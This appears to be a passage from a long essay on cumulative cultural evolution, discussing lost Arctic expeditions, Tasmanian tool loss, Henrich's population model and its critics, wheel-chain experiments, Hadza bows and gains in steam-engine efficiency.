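In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, set out to find the Northwest Passage with a large and well-equipped expedition. Ice trapped the ships for two winters, the second at King William Island, and all 129 men died. In *Culture*, a short essay for the Leakey Foundation, Boyd attributes the deaths mainly to starvation and scurvy. He asks why the British couldn't find enough food where the Central Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years.

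Boyd and colleagues answer by listing what the Inuit knew. In winter, when temperatures averaged about 25 degrees below zero, they wore closely fitted clothes made mainly from caribou skin. They built snow houses and, having no wood, heated them with soapstone lamps that burned seal fat. They ambushed seals at breathing holes with multi-part harpoons. In summer they speared fish in stone weirs and hunted seals and walrus from kayaks, and later in the year they hunted caribou with bows. Boyd and colleagues estimate that an instruction manual for Inuit technology alone would run to hundreds of pages.

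These skills also depended on one another. A sailor who worked out how to sew a caribou coat would still have needed a way to hunt caribou, a method of curing hides, and needles and thread. The lamps were no use without seals. So a partial success would have brought little benefit, and each failed attempt used up food and strength that the men couldn't replace. Boyd and colleagues conclude that two years was ample time to learn and that the men failed because an individual can't invent such technology.

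### Illness, bad luck and bad leadership

Factors other than missing knowledge also helped kill these men. The BBC blames the Australian disaster on poor leadership, bad planning and misfortune. Australian Book Review calls parts of the expedition "shambolic" and counts seven deaths. Some of Franklin's men fell ill early. Carleton College's *Searches & Final Moments* describes three graves at the camp where the expedition spent its first winter, before the ice trapped the ships off King William Island. OpenEvo's *Lost explorers*, a summary of Henrich's argument written for teachers, also lists disease among the causes of such deaths.

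Bad planning explains why Burke's party was stranded, but not why they couldn't feed themselves where other people could. Illness is harder to separate from ignorance. Scurvy and beriberi come from a poor diet, so knowing what to eat would have prevented them, but the three early deaths on Franklin's expedition may have had other causes, and sick men are less able to invent anything. The size of Franklin's expedition may also have mattered. Inuit groups were small, and it isn't clear that the land around King William Island could have fed 129 extra men, even if they had all hunted like Inuit.

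King's survival is the best evidence that access to the Yandruwandha determined who lived. He had been through the same ordeal as Burke and Wills, and he recovered among people who knew how to live there. But they fed him, so his survival doesn't show that he learned their methods, and he was only one man. Writers also tend to choose expeditions that ended in disaster, because those are famous, and a fair estimate would have to include the stranded parties who coped.

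Franklin's men had ships, guns and preserved food, all products of a large stock of inherited knowledge. But that stock did not include how to live in the Arctic once the supplies ran out, and the men, though intelligent, could not work it out in two years.

### What disappeared in Tasmania

People reached Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when they could walk there from Australia. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge and eventually left a strait 200 kilometres wide. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) reports that when Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanian toolkit had only about 24 items. Men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of the Tasmanian tools and hundreds of others, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, nets, mounted adzes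 and sewn bark canoes.

Bone tools have the clearest history. Tasmanians were making them at least 18,000 years ago. At the Rocky Cape site, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from three to one 7,000 years ago to fifteen to one 4,000 years ago, and bone tools disappeared about 500 years later. Wear marks suggest that people used some of them to make warm clothing, so the loss of bone tools may be linked to the loss of such clothing. Europeans saw Tasmanians with wallaby skins slung over their shoulders and grease or ochre on their bare skin, while people in southern Australia wore snug possum-skin cloaks.

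Fish bones were common at Tasmanian sites between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago and had vanished by 3,800 years ago, although the rest of the diet hardly changed. Early European visitors reported that the Tasmanians were surprised to see them catch fish and refused to eat any. There was no general decline, since stone tools became somewhat smaller and finer during the same period.

Almost every part of this record is in dispute. Henrich himself describes the missing tools as ones the Tasmanians had "lost, or never developed". Tools they once made and then gave up are evidence that the toolkit shrank, but tools they never had may only show that they missed inventions that spread on the mainland after the seas rose. Everett Bassett has argued that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that seal bones continue through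 the later layers while fish bones do not, and that his argument doesn't depend on fishing.

Other archaeologists think the Tasmanians made sensible choices, because seals and seabirds were a better source of food than fish, and grease may have kept out the weather better than clothes. Henrich responds by comparing the Tasmanians with the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who lived in a similar but colder maritime climate and also ate seals, birds and shellfish. The Fuegians had bows, nets, fishing spears and sewn capes, and they made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process that used seven different tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes climate a poor explanation for the whole pattern, though the Tasmanians may still have had good local reasons for giving up a particular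 tool.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points were also easy to make, since it only took breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians wove baskets, built waterproof shelters and bark canoes, mined ochre and made shell necklaces, and several of these tasks were surely harder. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich calls them crude rafts that women had to tow by swimming. If Vaesen and colleagues are right about the bone points, Tasmania is a poor example of people losing their most difficult skills.

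Similar losses have been reported outside Tasmania. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described Pacific islanders who no longer made the seagoing canoes in which their ancestors must have arrived. In the Torres Islands, people had only flimsy bamboo catamarans, which were useless for fishing. People in the neighbouring Banks Islands had lost their canoes altogether and were slowly relearning how to build them. Henrich admits that Rivers's evidence is too thin to favour any one explanation for the losses.

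### Henrich's model

Henrich proposed that the Tasmanians lost skills because too few people were left to learn from one another. He modeled a single skill, such as making nets, in a population of *N* learners, where each new generation copies the most skilled person in the previous one.

Most learners end up worse than the person they copied, and the most likely loss is *a*. But learners also differ from one another, by an amount that depends on the spread, *b*, and a few do better than the person they copied, through luck or experiment. Henrich describes the results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its average is 0.577*b* above its most likely value, so the average learner falls short of the person they copied by *a* − 0.577*b*.

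On average, the best of *N* learners is *b* ln *N* above the mean. If the curve's peak is at *m*, the chance that one learner ends up below a skill level *x* is exp(−exp(−(*x* − *m*)/*b*)). The chance that all *N* learners do is that number raised to the power *N*, which gives the same curve moved up by *b* ln *N*.

Each generation therefore gains *b* ln *N* by copying the best person instead of an average one, and loses *a* − 0.577*b* because the copying is imperfect. Taking the loss from the gain gives

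change in mean skill per generation = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill grows only if this is above zero, which means that *N* must be greater than exp(*a*/*b* − 0.577).

Suppose *b* is 1. A skill with *a* = 5 needs about 83 learners to keep improving, while a harder one with *a* = 7 needs about 616. A population of 1,000 improves at both, by about 2.5 and 0.5 units per generation. If the population falls to 100, the first skill still improves by about 0.2 units per generation, but the second gets worse by about 1.8. As people get worse at the harder skill, Henrich expects them to switch to something easier to learn, such as a one-piece spear instead of a barbed one. This could explain why Tasmanian stone tools improved while other skills declined.

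For Tasmania, Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 people at the time of European contact. Counting only one sex and excluding children and perhaps older people leaves 800 to 1,000 learners for a given skill. By the formula, 1,000 learners can maintain skills with *a*/*b* up to about 7.5, and 4,000 learners up to about 8.9. Because this limit depends on the logarithm of *N*, even a fourfold fall in population endangers only a fairly narrow band of skills. Henrich had no measurements of *a* or *b* for real tools and hoped that experiments would supply them, so the model shows how such a loss could happen but not that bone tools or nets were among the endangered skills.

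### The critics and the reply

The anthropologist Dwight Read criticised the model early on. In *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, his reply to Henrich's defence of it, he argues that models of this kind contradict what we know about hunter-gatherers, and that this one doesn't work for Tasmania.

Vaesen and colleagues mainly question the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. In their simulations, population size does not affect skill if people learn only from a parent or copy whatever is most common, and it matters only within a certain range if they copy at random. They cite several studies in which people in small-scale societies learn mostly from their parents. They also doubt that a less skilled population has to give up a difficult tool. People who have lost their best net-makers could practise more, trade with their neighbours, or accept a smaller catch.

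A larger population may not help when changing one part of a skill alters how well other parts work. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* simulates such skills, with up to 50 parts, in populations of 10 and 500 over 100 generations. When learners tend to copy more skilled people but don't always find the best one, the larger population does better at simple skills but loses its consistent advantage at highly interconnected ones. This is because one copying mistake can spoil an interconnected skill, and good performers are hard to tell from mediocre ones. In two such cases, even 10,000 people did no better than 10. When everyone can find the best person to copy, the larger population mostly regains its advantage.

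Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to Vaesen and colleagues in the 2016 paper *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They point out that the original paper already considered learning from parents. If people copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole formula is multiplied by *p*, which slows change but doesn't alter the number of learners needed unless *p* is zero. They also argue that the studies of parental learning describe two stages, in which children first learn from their parents and later copy others who do better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters. Other models with quite different assumptions and several laboratory experiments also link population size or contact to the growth of skill.

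This answers the objection about parents fairly well. It helps less with Tasmania, because Henrich and colleagues left that evidence for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on one case.

Comparisons between living or recent societies have produced mixed results. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) examined 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause, and two of them supported the population claim. In several of the other six, the risk of food running short predicted complex tools better than population size did. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) quotes a similar count, in which more than two-thirds of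 the tests failed to support the claim.

Henrich and colleagues object that many of these studies used census figures, although the theory concerns everyone who shares information. A small band in regular contact with its neighbours may belong to a very large pool of learners. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test unless researchers measure contact separately. Vaesen and colleagues note that neither of the two studies supporting the theory accounted for specialists, such as smiths and carpenters, who tend to be more common in larger societies and have more time to master one craft. The population effect seems likely in some conditions, but the evidence doesn't make it a general law and is weakest for hunter-gatherers like the Tasmanians.

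### Needing a stock and adding to it

Capable adults on the lost expeditions, with every reason to succeed, could not replace a local stock of knowledge in a few weeks or even two years. Their failure supports one part of the reply from culture, but it can't establish the strong form, in which individuals add almost nothing.

One observant person may have worked out how to prepare nardoo in a few seasons, by trying different methods and watching who fell ill, or dozens of people may each have discovered part of the method by chance over thousands of years. Wills would have been equally helpless either way.

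The loss of a tool doesn't show that people were unable to reinvent it. In Henrich's model, people may reinvent a skill many times and still lose it because too few others learn it well enough to preserve it. Archaeologists would find no trace of those inventors. Large populations have more inventors and are also less likely to lose an invention by chance, according to *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, but only the second effect preserves accumulated knowledge.

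The model even requires individuals to make a difference. If all learners made the same mistakes, *b* would be zero and skill would fall by the amount *a* every generation, regardless of population size. All the growth comes from the few who do better than the person they copied. Henrich attributes their success to lucky errors and occasional experiments, but the equation would be the same if they succeeded through insight. The equation also provides no scale for comparing one person's improvement with everything that person inherited.

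Vaesen and Houkes (2017) conclude in *Complexity and technological evolution* that the available evidence doesn't settle whether humans are unique in producing technologies that no one could invent alone. Showing that a technology is of this kind would require specifying how complex it must be before one person couldn't invent it. The lost expeditions can't be used to set that limit, because hunger and illness stopped the men long before they had invented all they could.

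## The rolling wheel experiments and the Hadza bow

The cognitive niche hypothesis suggests that the inventors of the harpoon and the bow reasoned their way to good designs, while the cultural niche hypothesis allows that they kept whatever happened to work. Nobody can question those inventors now, so researchers have started small traditions in the laboratory and tested what people understood as their designs improved. The best-known of these experiments use a wheel that rolls down a sloping track.

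### A wheel with four weights

Maxime Derex, who studies cultural evolution, ran the first wheel experiment in Lille, France, and published it in 2019 with Boyd, Mesoudi and Jean-François Bonnefon. The wheel had four spokes, each with a sliding weight of about 100 grams that fitted into any of 12 positions, which allowed 12⁴, or 20,736, arrangements. A student chose an arrangement on a computer, an experimenter set up the real wheel to match, and the student saw how fast it covered about a metre. After five trials the next student took over, knowing only the predecessor's last two arrangements and their speeds. Fourteen chains of five students took part, and part of each student's pay depended on how well the next one did.

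Two physical properties determine how fast the wheel rolls. One is its moment of inertia, which measures how hard the wheel is to set spinning. Each weight adds its mass times the square of its distance from the axle, *mr*², to this inertia. The outermost position was nearly six times as far from the axle as the innermost, so a weight there added about 33 times as much inertia. Moving all the weights inwards therefore makes the wheel spin up faster.

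The other property is the position of the centre of mass, the point where the wheel's weight balances. This point lies on the axle if all four weights are equally far out. It lies above the axle and towards the downhill side if the top and right-hand weights are farther out than the others, and gravity then gives the wheel a better start. The right-hand weight has more leverage at first, but the top weight has twice as far to fall, so it releases more energy.

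Moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also adds inertia, so there is a trade-off between the two properties. One good compromise is to keep three weights close to the axle and move only the top one out.

### Faster wheels, no better understood

In the first generation, the students' final wheels averaged 123.6 metres per hour, or about 29 seconds for a metre. By the fifth generation the average was 145.7, or about 25 seconds. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so four handovers closed a little over 70% of the gap.

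After their five trials, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that neither would. Random guessing would give about 3.3 correct answers. The first generation averaged 4.60 and the fifth 4.47, so by this test the last students understood the wheels no better than the first, though they built much better ones. The Lille team had predicted both results from the cultural niche hypothesis.

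In another 14 chains, the students also passed on a written theory of what made the wheel fast. Speeds rose at about the same rate as before, and only the final generation showed slightly better understanding. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that covered both properties, while 32 received one that covered a single property and 18 received one that covered neither.

These theories also narrowed what people tried. Students who had read about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels, and then did better on test questions about inertia but worse on those about the centre of mass. A theory about the centre of mass had the opposite effect. Some students with no theory happened to build only balanced wheels, and they had the same gap in their understanding of the centre of mass. The theories therefore probably did harm by keeping people from trying wheels that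 would have taught them more.

The students contributed more than trial and error. The Lille team pointed out that the students did not search at random. Their wheels had the centre of mass on the axle or in the upper right quarter much more often than chance would produce, and the team was certain that this sped up the improvement. That is an individual contribution, even if the students couldn't have explained it. The team couldn't tell whether it came from an intuitive sense of physics, experience with similar objects or school. If it came from school, some of the credit belongs to the accumulated stock of knowledge.

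The first student in each chain also made a good deal of progress alone. The payment scheme treated 96 metres per hour as the slowest speed for a wheel that rolled at all, which is 58 metres per hour below the maximum. The first students covered nearly half of that range in five trials, and the next four generations together added somewhat less. This comparison overstates the first students' progress, because even a random wheel would usually beat the slowest one, but much of the final speed was still reached before anyone had copied anything.

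### The dispute over the test

A team in Lyon repeated the experiment because they doubted its conclusion. Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, argue that technology improves because people can reason about physical objects, often without words, and apply what they learn in one situation to another. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the team describes replacing the wooden axle with a steel one, writing two tests of understanding with 24 items and four options, none of which was "no difference", and adding a control group who had never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with speed.

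The longer test may have picked up a change that ten questions missed. But even if understanding did rise, the faster wheels may have caused the rise rather than resulted from it, since someone who inherits a good wheel can learn by experimenting with it. The Lyon team also argue, in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, that people use reasoning to reconstruct a design rather than copying it blindly, and that this leads different people towards the same good solutions. If that is right, the line between social learning and individual reasoning is less clear than the Lille team assumed.

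A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, ran the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 participants in 18 chains (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). They used the ten pairs of wheels from Lille but, like the Lyon team, removed the "no difference" answer. They also graded each participant's written theory from 0 to 4. In some chains the experimenter asked participants to explain their reasoning as they worked, and in others participants passed on their two best wheels instead of their last two. Neither change made much difference.

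Wheels got faster in Gothenburg too, and their speed was related to the quality of the theories but not to scores on the ten pairs. Theory quality rose by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations, then fell in the fifth, whose members knew that nobody would read what they wrote. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed, because participants practise building wheels but are then tested on comparing pictures of them. On this view, the flat scores in Lille are poor evidence of what the students had learned.

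The criticism of the test is fair, but the theories are also an imperfect measure of understanding. Everyone in Gothenburg except the first person in each chain had read a predecessor's theory, so later theories may have been better partly because people repeated good ones. *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) shows how readily people repeat theories they have read. In its experiment, 200 people worked alone with the Lille wheel, most of them after reading a theory that was correct, partly correct or misleading. None of the 40 who read nothing came up with the correct theory in five trials. Of those who read the correct theory, 45% wrote it down afterwards. But 30% of those who read the misleading theory also repeated it, although they had just seen the true speeds of five wheels.

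In the same experiment, people who had read the correct theory, or the one about inertia, built a faster final wheel than people who had read nothing, so understanding does help. Theories made little difference in Lille because the students seldom had a good one to pass on.

Högberg and colleagues object more broadly that the wheel experiment measures behaviour, not cognition. Several kinds of thinking could have produced the same chain of improving wheels. The setting was also unlike any real craft. Participants moved sliders on a screen, and some didn't notice at first that there was a real wheel in front of them. They had all been to school in rich countries and knew some physics. Högberg and colleagues therefore doubt that the experiment can reveal much about how early humans thought. In their view, social learning and causal reasoning evolved together and can't be separated.

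### Removing the causes

One way to study causal reasoning without testing what people understand is to vary whether there is anything to understand. *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology* (Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, 2026) does this with three versions of the task, each run with 30 chains of five people. In the first, participants saw a simulated wheel. In the second, they saw only four sliders and a payment, and did not know that the payments came from the physics of a wheel. In the third, they saw the same sliders, but a computer had shuffled the payments among the 20,736 settings. Within a chain, a given setting always paid the same amount, but nobody could have predicted how much.

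Payments rose over the generations in all three versions, including the shuffled one, where people could improve only by finding a better setting by chance and passing it on. This is the clearest evidence in the wheel experiments that copying can improve a design without any understanding. This kind of improvement is modest, though, because a chain of five people with five trials each amounts to 25 random tries in which people can keep a good setting when they find one.

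People did much better when there was a pattern to find. In the first experiment, they earned about 11 pence more per trial with the ordinary sliders than with the shuffled ones, out of a maximum of 40. That figure was misleading because people like symmetrical settings, and a balanced wheel always rolls. Saral and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 450 new participants, in which the right-hand weight was heavier and the aim was to make the wheel roll as slowly as possible without stopping. The advantage fell to about 3.9 pence. With shuffled payments, copying raised earnings by about 0.97 pence per generation, so having a pattern was worth about as much as four generations of copying.

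Most of that advantage appeared in the first three generations. The slowest wheels were close to wheels that didn't roll at all and paid nothing, and people's idea of what worked was too rough for them to avoid those designs. Saral and colleagues suggest that causal reasoning generally helps most when a design is poor and there are many ways to improve it, and less when only fine adjustments remain.

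Seeing the wheel did not help participants overall. Those who saw it made more sensible first guesses, but those with plain sliders soon caught up. This counts against the Lyon team's emphasis on a special ability to reason about physical things, although people may need such an ability more when they have to make something new.

The comparison with shuffled payments doesn't completely isolate reasoning. Where payments follow a pattern, good settings tend to be close to other good settings, so someone who makes small changes and keeps the improvements will do better even without understanding the cause. Natural selection benefits from such patterns too. The 3.9 pence therefore includes both the value of reasoning and the advantage of working on a problem that rewards small steps.

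### What to teach, and what looks right

A design that works can discourage people from looking for a better one. Derex and colleagues give an example from early jet engines. Engineers had attached the turbine blades to the central disc too close to the hot gas. The disc overheated, so they had to make it from a heavier, more expensive and less reliable steel. They took almost ten years to find the solution, which was to move the attachment point farther from the heat.

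This may depend on what people pass on. *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy* (Perez and Derex, 2026) compared passing on finished solutions with passing on rules of thumb. Traditional crafts have many such rules. For example, a kayak should be about three times as long as its paddler is tall, and the builder works out the rest. In the experiment, 400 people assigned eight guests to eight rooms, knowing that the guests had preferences but not what they were. After ten attempts, each person wrote down their best arrangement and a rule in the form "X and Y must be neighbours". The next person received either the arrangement or the rule.

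People who inherited a rule tried more arrangements than those who inherited a solution (an average of 9.2 out of 11, against 7.8), and their arrangements differed more from one another. They started with lower scores but caught up by experimenting, and by the last trial the two groups' scores did not reliably differ. Both groups did better than the people they had learned from. The rules improved over three generations when people passed them on, but not when people passed on solutions instead. Social learning and individual effort were hard to separate here, because a rule helped little unless the person who inherited it searched for a good arrangement.

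The guests' preferences gave people no reason to favour a wrong answer, but the problem in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (Saral, Singh and colleagues, 2026) did. The 480 participants fed nine plants on a virtual field with blue, yellow or red nutrients, which cost 2, 6 and 10 points. One nutrient of any colour was enough for a plant, so the best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient, for 18 points in total. Half the participants saw only grey plants and the other half saw coloured ones, though the plants' colours had no effect on the harvest.

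With grey plants, scores rose by about 17 points per generation as people learned to use the cheap nutrient. With coloured plants, scores did not improve significantly over four generations. The most common solution was to match the nutrient to the plant's colour and mix two for a mixed colour, such as red and blue for purple. This cost about five times as much as the best solution. Participants could choose whose advice to follow, and in both groups they chose the highest scorer more than 70% of the time. But nearly everybody with coloured plants had the same idea, so there were few alternatives to choose from. The harvest also varied at random by up to 360 points when all nine plants were fed, which would easily have hidden a saving of about 80.

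This is a problem for the cultural niche hypothesis as well as for its rival. People copied success, as the theory predicts, but the tradition still did not improve, because most of them shared an intuition about causes that held it back. Individual judgement can therefore slow a tradition's improvement as well as speed it up. The wheel experiments may make both culture and reasoning look more effective than they are, because the students' first guesses happened to be good.

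### Asking the bow makers

The Hadza of northern Tanzania depend for food on bows they make themselves, so a study of their bow making avoids the complaint that laboratory tasks are artificial. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* describes such a study, which Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood published in 2021. More than 95% of Hadza men own a bow, and boys start making their own as young as three. Harris and Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps.

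Harris and colleagues asked the men how small changes to a bow would affect the speed of the arrow or the noise of the shot. The questions included changes to draw weight (the force it takes to pull the string back) and brace height (the distance between the string and the inside of the bow at rest). Such changes often improve one thing and worsen another. For example, adjusting the string for more speed may make the bow vibrate more. The researchers compared the men's answers with engineering research and experiments on bows.

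The bow makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom more than performance. Older men did no better than younger ones. There was also no statistical evidence that a few experts understood much more than everyone else, so specialists apparently didn't have the missing knowledge.

These results show that people can make and pass on an excellent bow while understanding only part of the theory behind it. They are weaker evidence about how the bow became excellent. The people who improved it may have understood the features they added, and later makers may have kept the features but forgotten the reasons. That would be unsurprising, because the physics of a bow never changes. In the fishing experiment by Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, only the chains in the stable environment, which mostly passed on bare instructions, caught better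 fish over the generations. The Gothenburg team's objection to the wheel test also applies here, because a man may have hands-on knowledge that doesn't show in his interview predictions. Harris told ASU News that the two hypotheses needn't exclude each other, and that bow makers were more likely to understand some features of their equipment than others.

### Improving a bow and inventing one

Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, argues that the wheel experiments are limited in what they can show because they all begin with a wheel, whereas cumulative culture involves two processes. In what he calls Type I, people optimize a design that uses a fixed set of natural effects. In Type II, they bring in an effect the design did not use before. A spear-thrower works by leverage, while a bow also stores energy in bent wood, so people could not arrive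 at a bow just by adjusting a spear-thrower.

Optimization can greatly improve a design without much understanding. Over several centuries, the sound holes of the violin and its ancestors changed from circles to the familiar *f* shape, which doubled the power of the air resonance. Over the next two centuries, the holes grew about 30% longer and the power rose by roughly another 60%. Derex reports that this pace is consistent with makers copying each other slightly inaccurately and people keeping the instruments that sounded strongest, though some makers may have experimented on purpose.

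But optimization stops at the best design the existing effects allow. The earliest bicycles had no pedals, and riders pushed them along with their feet. Pedals on the front wheel added leverage, and makers then kept enlarging that wheel because a bigger one carried the rider farther with each turn. Eventually the wheel was so big that the bicycle was dangerously unstable. A chain drive solved the problem because speed no longer depended on wheel size.

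Someone choosing at random in the Lille experiment had a 1 in 20,736 chance of finding the best wheel on the first attempt. Derex argues that the chance of making a bow by accident is effectively zero. Bending a stick and letting it spring back does nothing for a hunter, so there is no reward for taking the next step. Somebody has to see that the effect might be useful, combine it with a string and an arrow, and put in work that may fail. Derex expects causal reasoning and the ability to plan for a distant goal to matter most in such cases. The ancient Greeks knew that rubbed amber attracts light objects, but the effect remained a curiosity for about two thousand years.

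Accidents can also introduce new effects when the benefit is immediate. An animal that cracks a nut by chance while playing with stones gets to eat it, and may later find that nuts crack more easily on a hard surface. Muthukrishna and his co-workers trace most big leaps to accidents and new combinations, but by Derex's argument, a long series of accidents would need a reward at every step, and most useful effects don't bring one. This argument is plausible, but it rests on examples, and the wheel experiments can't test it.

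*The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) provides some experimental support. Derex and Boyd had people and simple learning programs produce virtual artefacts, and found that human reasoning played an important part in the innovations. They also found that groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time. But a group has more working hours than one person, so its advantage may come from the extra labour.

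A later experiment took the extra labour into account. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, asked students to build virtual totem poles. The students first had to discover simple tools, then combine them into better ones, such as an axe for cutting logs. Some students worked alone for four 25-minute sessions on different days. Others worked in chains of four, with one session each, and inherited a list of everything their predecessor had discovered.

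Given the same total time, the students who worked alone did far better than the chains. They had more discoveries to rebuild at the start of each session, but with practice they needed only about 3 minutes to do it by the fourth session, while the last person in a chain needed almost 9. The people in the chains also didn't know which combinations their predecessors had tried without success. A tradition has the advantage only when the work takes more time than one person can give it, and the makers of the bow had thousands of years to develop it.

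## The steam engine and its many improvers

Patents, letters and more than a century of performance figures survive for the steam engine, whereas nobody recorded who improved the bow. Engineers measured how much water an engine could pump for each bushel of coal, so we can follow the gains from design to design and see roughly who made them. James Watt, the most famous of the inventors, about doubled the efficiency of the best earlier engines. Over the next half-century, engineers in Cornwall, few of them famous, raised efficiency to nearly four times his best figure.

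### A cylinder that had to be hot and cold

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger, built the first successful steam engine in 1712 with John Calley, a plumber and glazier. The engine pumped water out of mines. A beam rocked on a pivot, with the pump rod hanging from one end and a piston from the other. The weight of the rod pulled the piston up while steam filled the cylinder underneath it. A valve then shut off the steam, and a jet of cold water inside the cylinder condensed it. Since water takes up far less room than steam, this left a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down, and the other end of the beam lifted the pump rod.

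The jet of cold water cooled the cylinder as well as the steam. On every stroke, some of the fresh steam's heat went into rewarming the metal instead of driving the pump. This waste hardly mattered at a coal mine, but it was expensive at the tin and copper mines of Cornwall, which burned coal shipped from Wales.

Newcomen's engine had two important predecessors. In 1690 Denis Papin described a piston that the atmosphere drove down when steam condensed beneath it, but he used one vessel as boiler, cylinder and condenser, and the device couldn't repeat its stroke. Thomas Savery's pump of 1698 had a separate boiler but no piston. In effect, Newcomen gave Papin's piston a separate boiler. He also made it a machine that local craftsmen could build, with a copper boiler like those in breweries.

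Watt, who made scientific instruments at the University of Glasgow, came to the problem while repairing a model Newcomen engine. He started with small changes, such as using a wooden cylinder and measuring the cold water more carefully. Keeping the cylinder hot saved steam but reduced power, because water boils at a lower temperature in a vacuum, and some of the injected water boiled and spoiled the vacuum. Full power required a cold cylinder, so no adjustment of the existing parts could give the engine both full power and low fuel use.

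Michigan State University dates Watt's solution to May 1765, more than two years after he began studying the engine. He let the used steam escape into a second vessel, the condenser, and cooled it there, so the cylinder could stay hot while the condenser stayed cold. This change doesn't fit neatly into either of Derex's two types of improvement. Watt introduced no new natural effect, but by working out why the old design was limited, he escaped a limit that adjusting that design could not have overcome.

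### What Watt took from others

Joseph Black, a professor at Glasgow, had discovered latent heat, the heat that water absorbs as it turns into steam without getting hotter. Black believed that this discovery had given Watt the idea for the condenser. Watt politely disagreed in a letter of 1814, printed as *History of the origin of Mr Watt's improvements on the steam-engine*. He had been puzzled that so little steam could heat so much cold water, and Black had explained why. But he wrote that the condenser came from two facts that were already known. Steam condenses on cold bodies, and water boils at low temperatures in a vacuum, as William Cullen and others had shown by experiment.

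Watt had an interest in protecting his reputation, though he could also quote Black calling him the "sole inventor" of the improvement. The dispute makes little difference to the argument that designers owe their speed to accumulated cultural knowledge, because Watt used other people's discoveries in both accounts.

John Smeaton, a leading engineer, surveyed working engines in 1769, then built a test engine at his house and varied one part at a time, measuring the results to find the best proportions. His work came too late to suggest the condenser to Watt, but it showed how much adjustment could improve the old design, and so how much Watt had added.

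Watt also needed other people's work and money to turn his idea for a condenser into a working engine. Newcomen had sealed the gap around his piston with leather and a layer of water, but Watt wanted to keep the cylinder hot, so he could not use water and needed a closer fit. John Wilkinson's boring mill of 1774 could cut cylinders accurately enough. The manufacturer Matthew Boulton helped fund the first full-scale engines, which ran in 1776, eleven years after Watt had the idea. The governor that later regulated the engines' speed came from windmills, and Watt's assistant John Southern invented the indicator, which drew a graph of the pressure in the cylinder.

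### How much each step added

Engineers measured an engine's fuel efficiency by its duty, the number of pounds of water it raised one foot per bushel of coal. The table's figures come from Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844) and Nuvolari's *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2001).

| Date | Engines | Duty in millions |
|---|---|---|
| 1769 | 15 Newcomen engines at Newcastle | average 5.6, best 7.4 |
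| 1772 | Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine | 9.5 |
| About 1778 | Two Watt engines that Smeaton tested | 18 and 18.5 |
| 1793 | 17 Watt engines in Cornwall | average 19.6 |
| 1798 | 21 Watt engines in Cornwall | average 15.8, best 27.5 |
| About 1821 | Cornish engines | average 28, best 47 |
| By 1844 | Cornish engines | average over 50, best over 100 |

Watt visited the best engine of the 1790s, and Pole reports that he called it perfect and expected no further improvement. The engine turned only about 4% of the coal's heat into useful work. A duty of 100 million corresponds to an efficiency of about 15%.

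Duty rose by a factor of 2.9 from Smeaton's engine to the best of Watt's, and by a further factor of at least 3.6 from there to the best engines of 1844. If we compare ratios, Watt's period accounts for about 40% of the improvement since 1769 and the Cornish engineers for about half. If we compare the extra water raised per bushel of coal, the Cornish share is nearly 80%. But Watt and a few partners doubled the duty within about six years of Smeaton's best engine, while a district of engineers took more than twenty years to double it again after 1821. Watt's individual contribution was much larger than that of a typical Cornish engineer.

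These comparisons are rough. A bushel of the Welsh coal used in Cornwall weighed about 12% more than a bushel of Newcastle coal, which inflates all the Cornish figures. An engine's performance also depended on its condition and size as well as its design. In the 1798 survey that Pole reproduces, one Watt engine reached only 6.1 million, less than a quarter of the best figure.

### Lean's Engine Reporter

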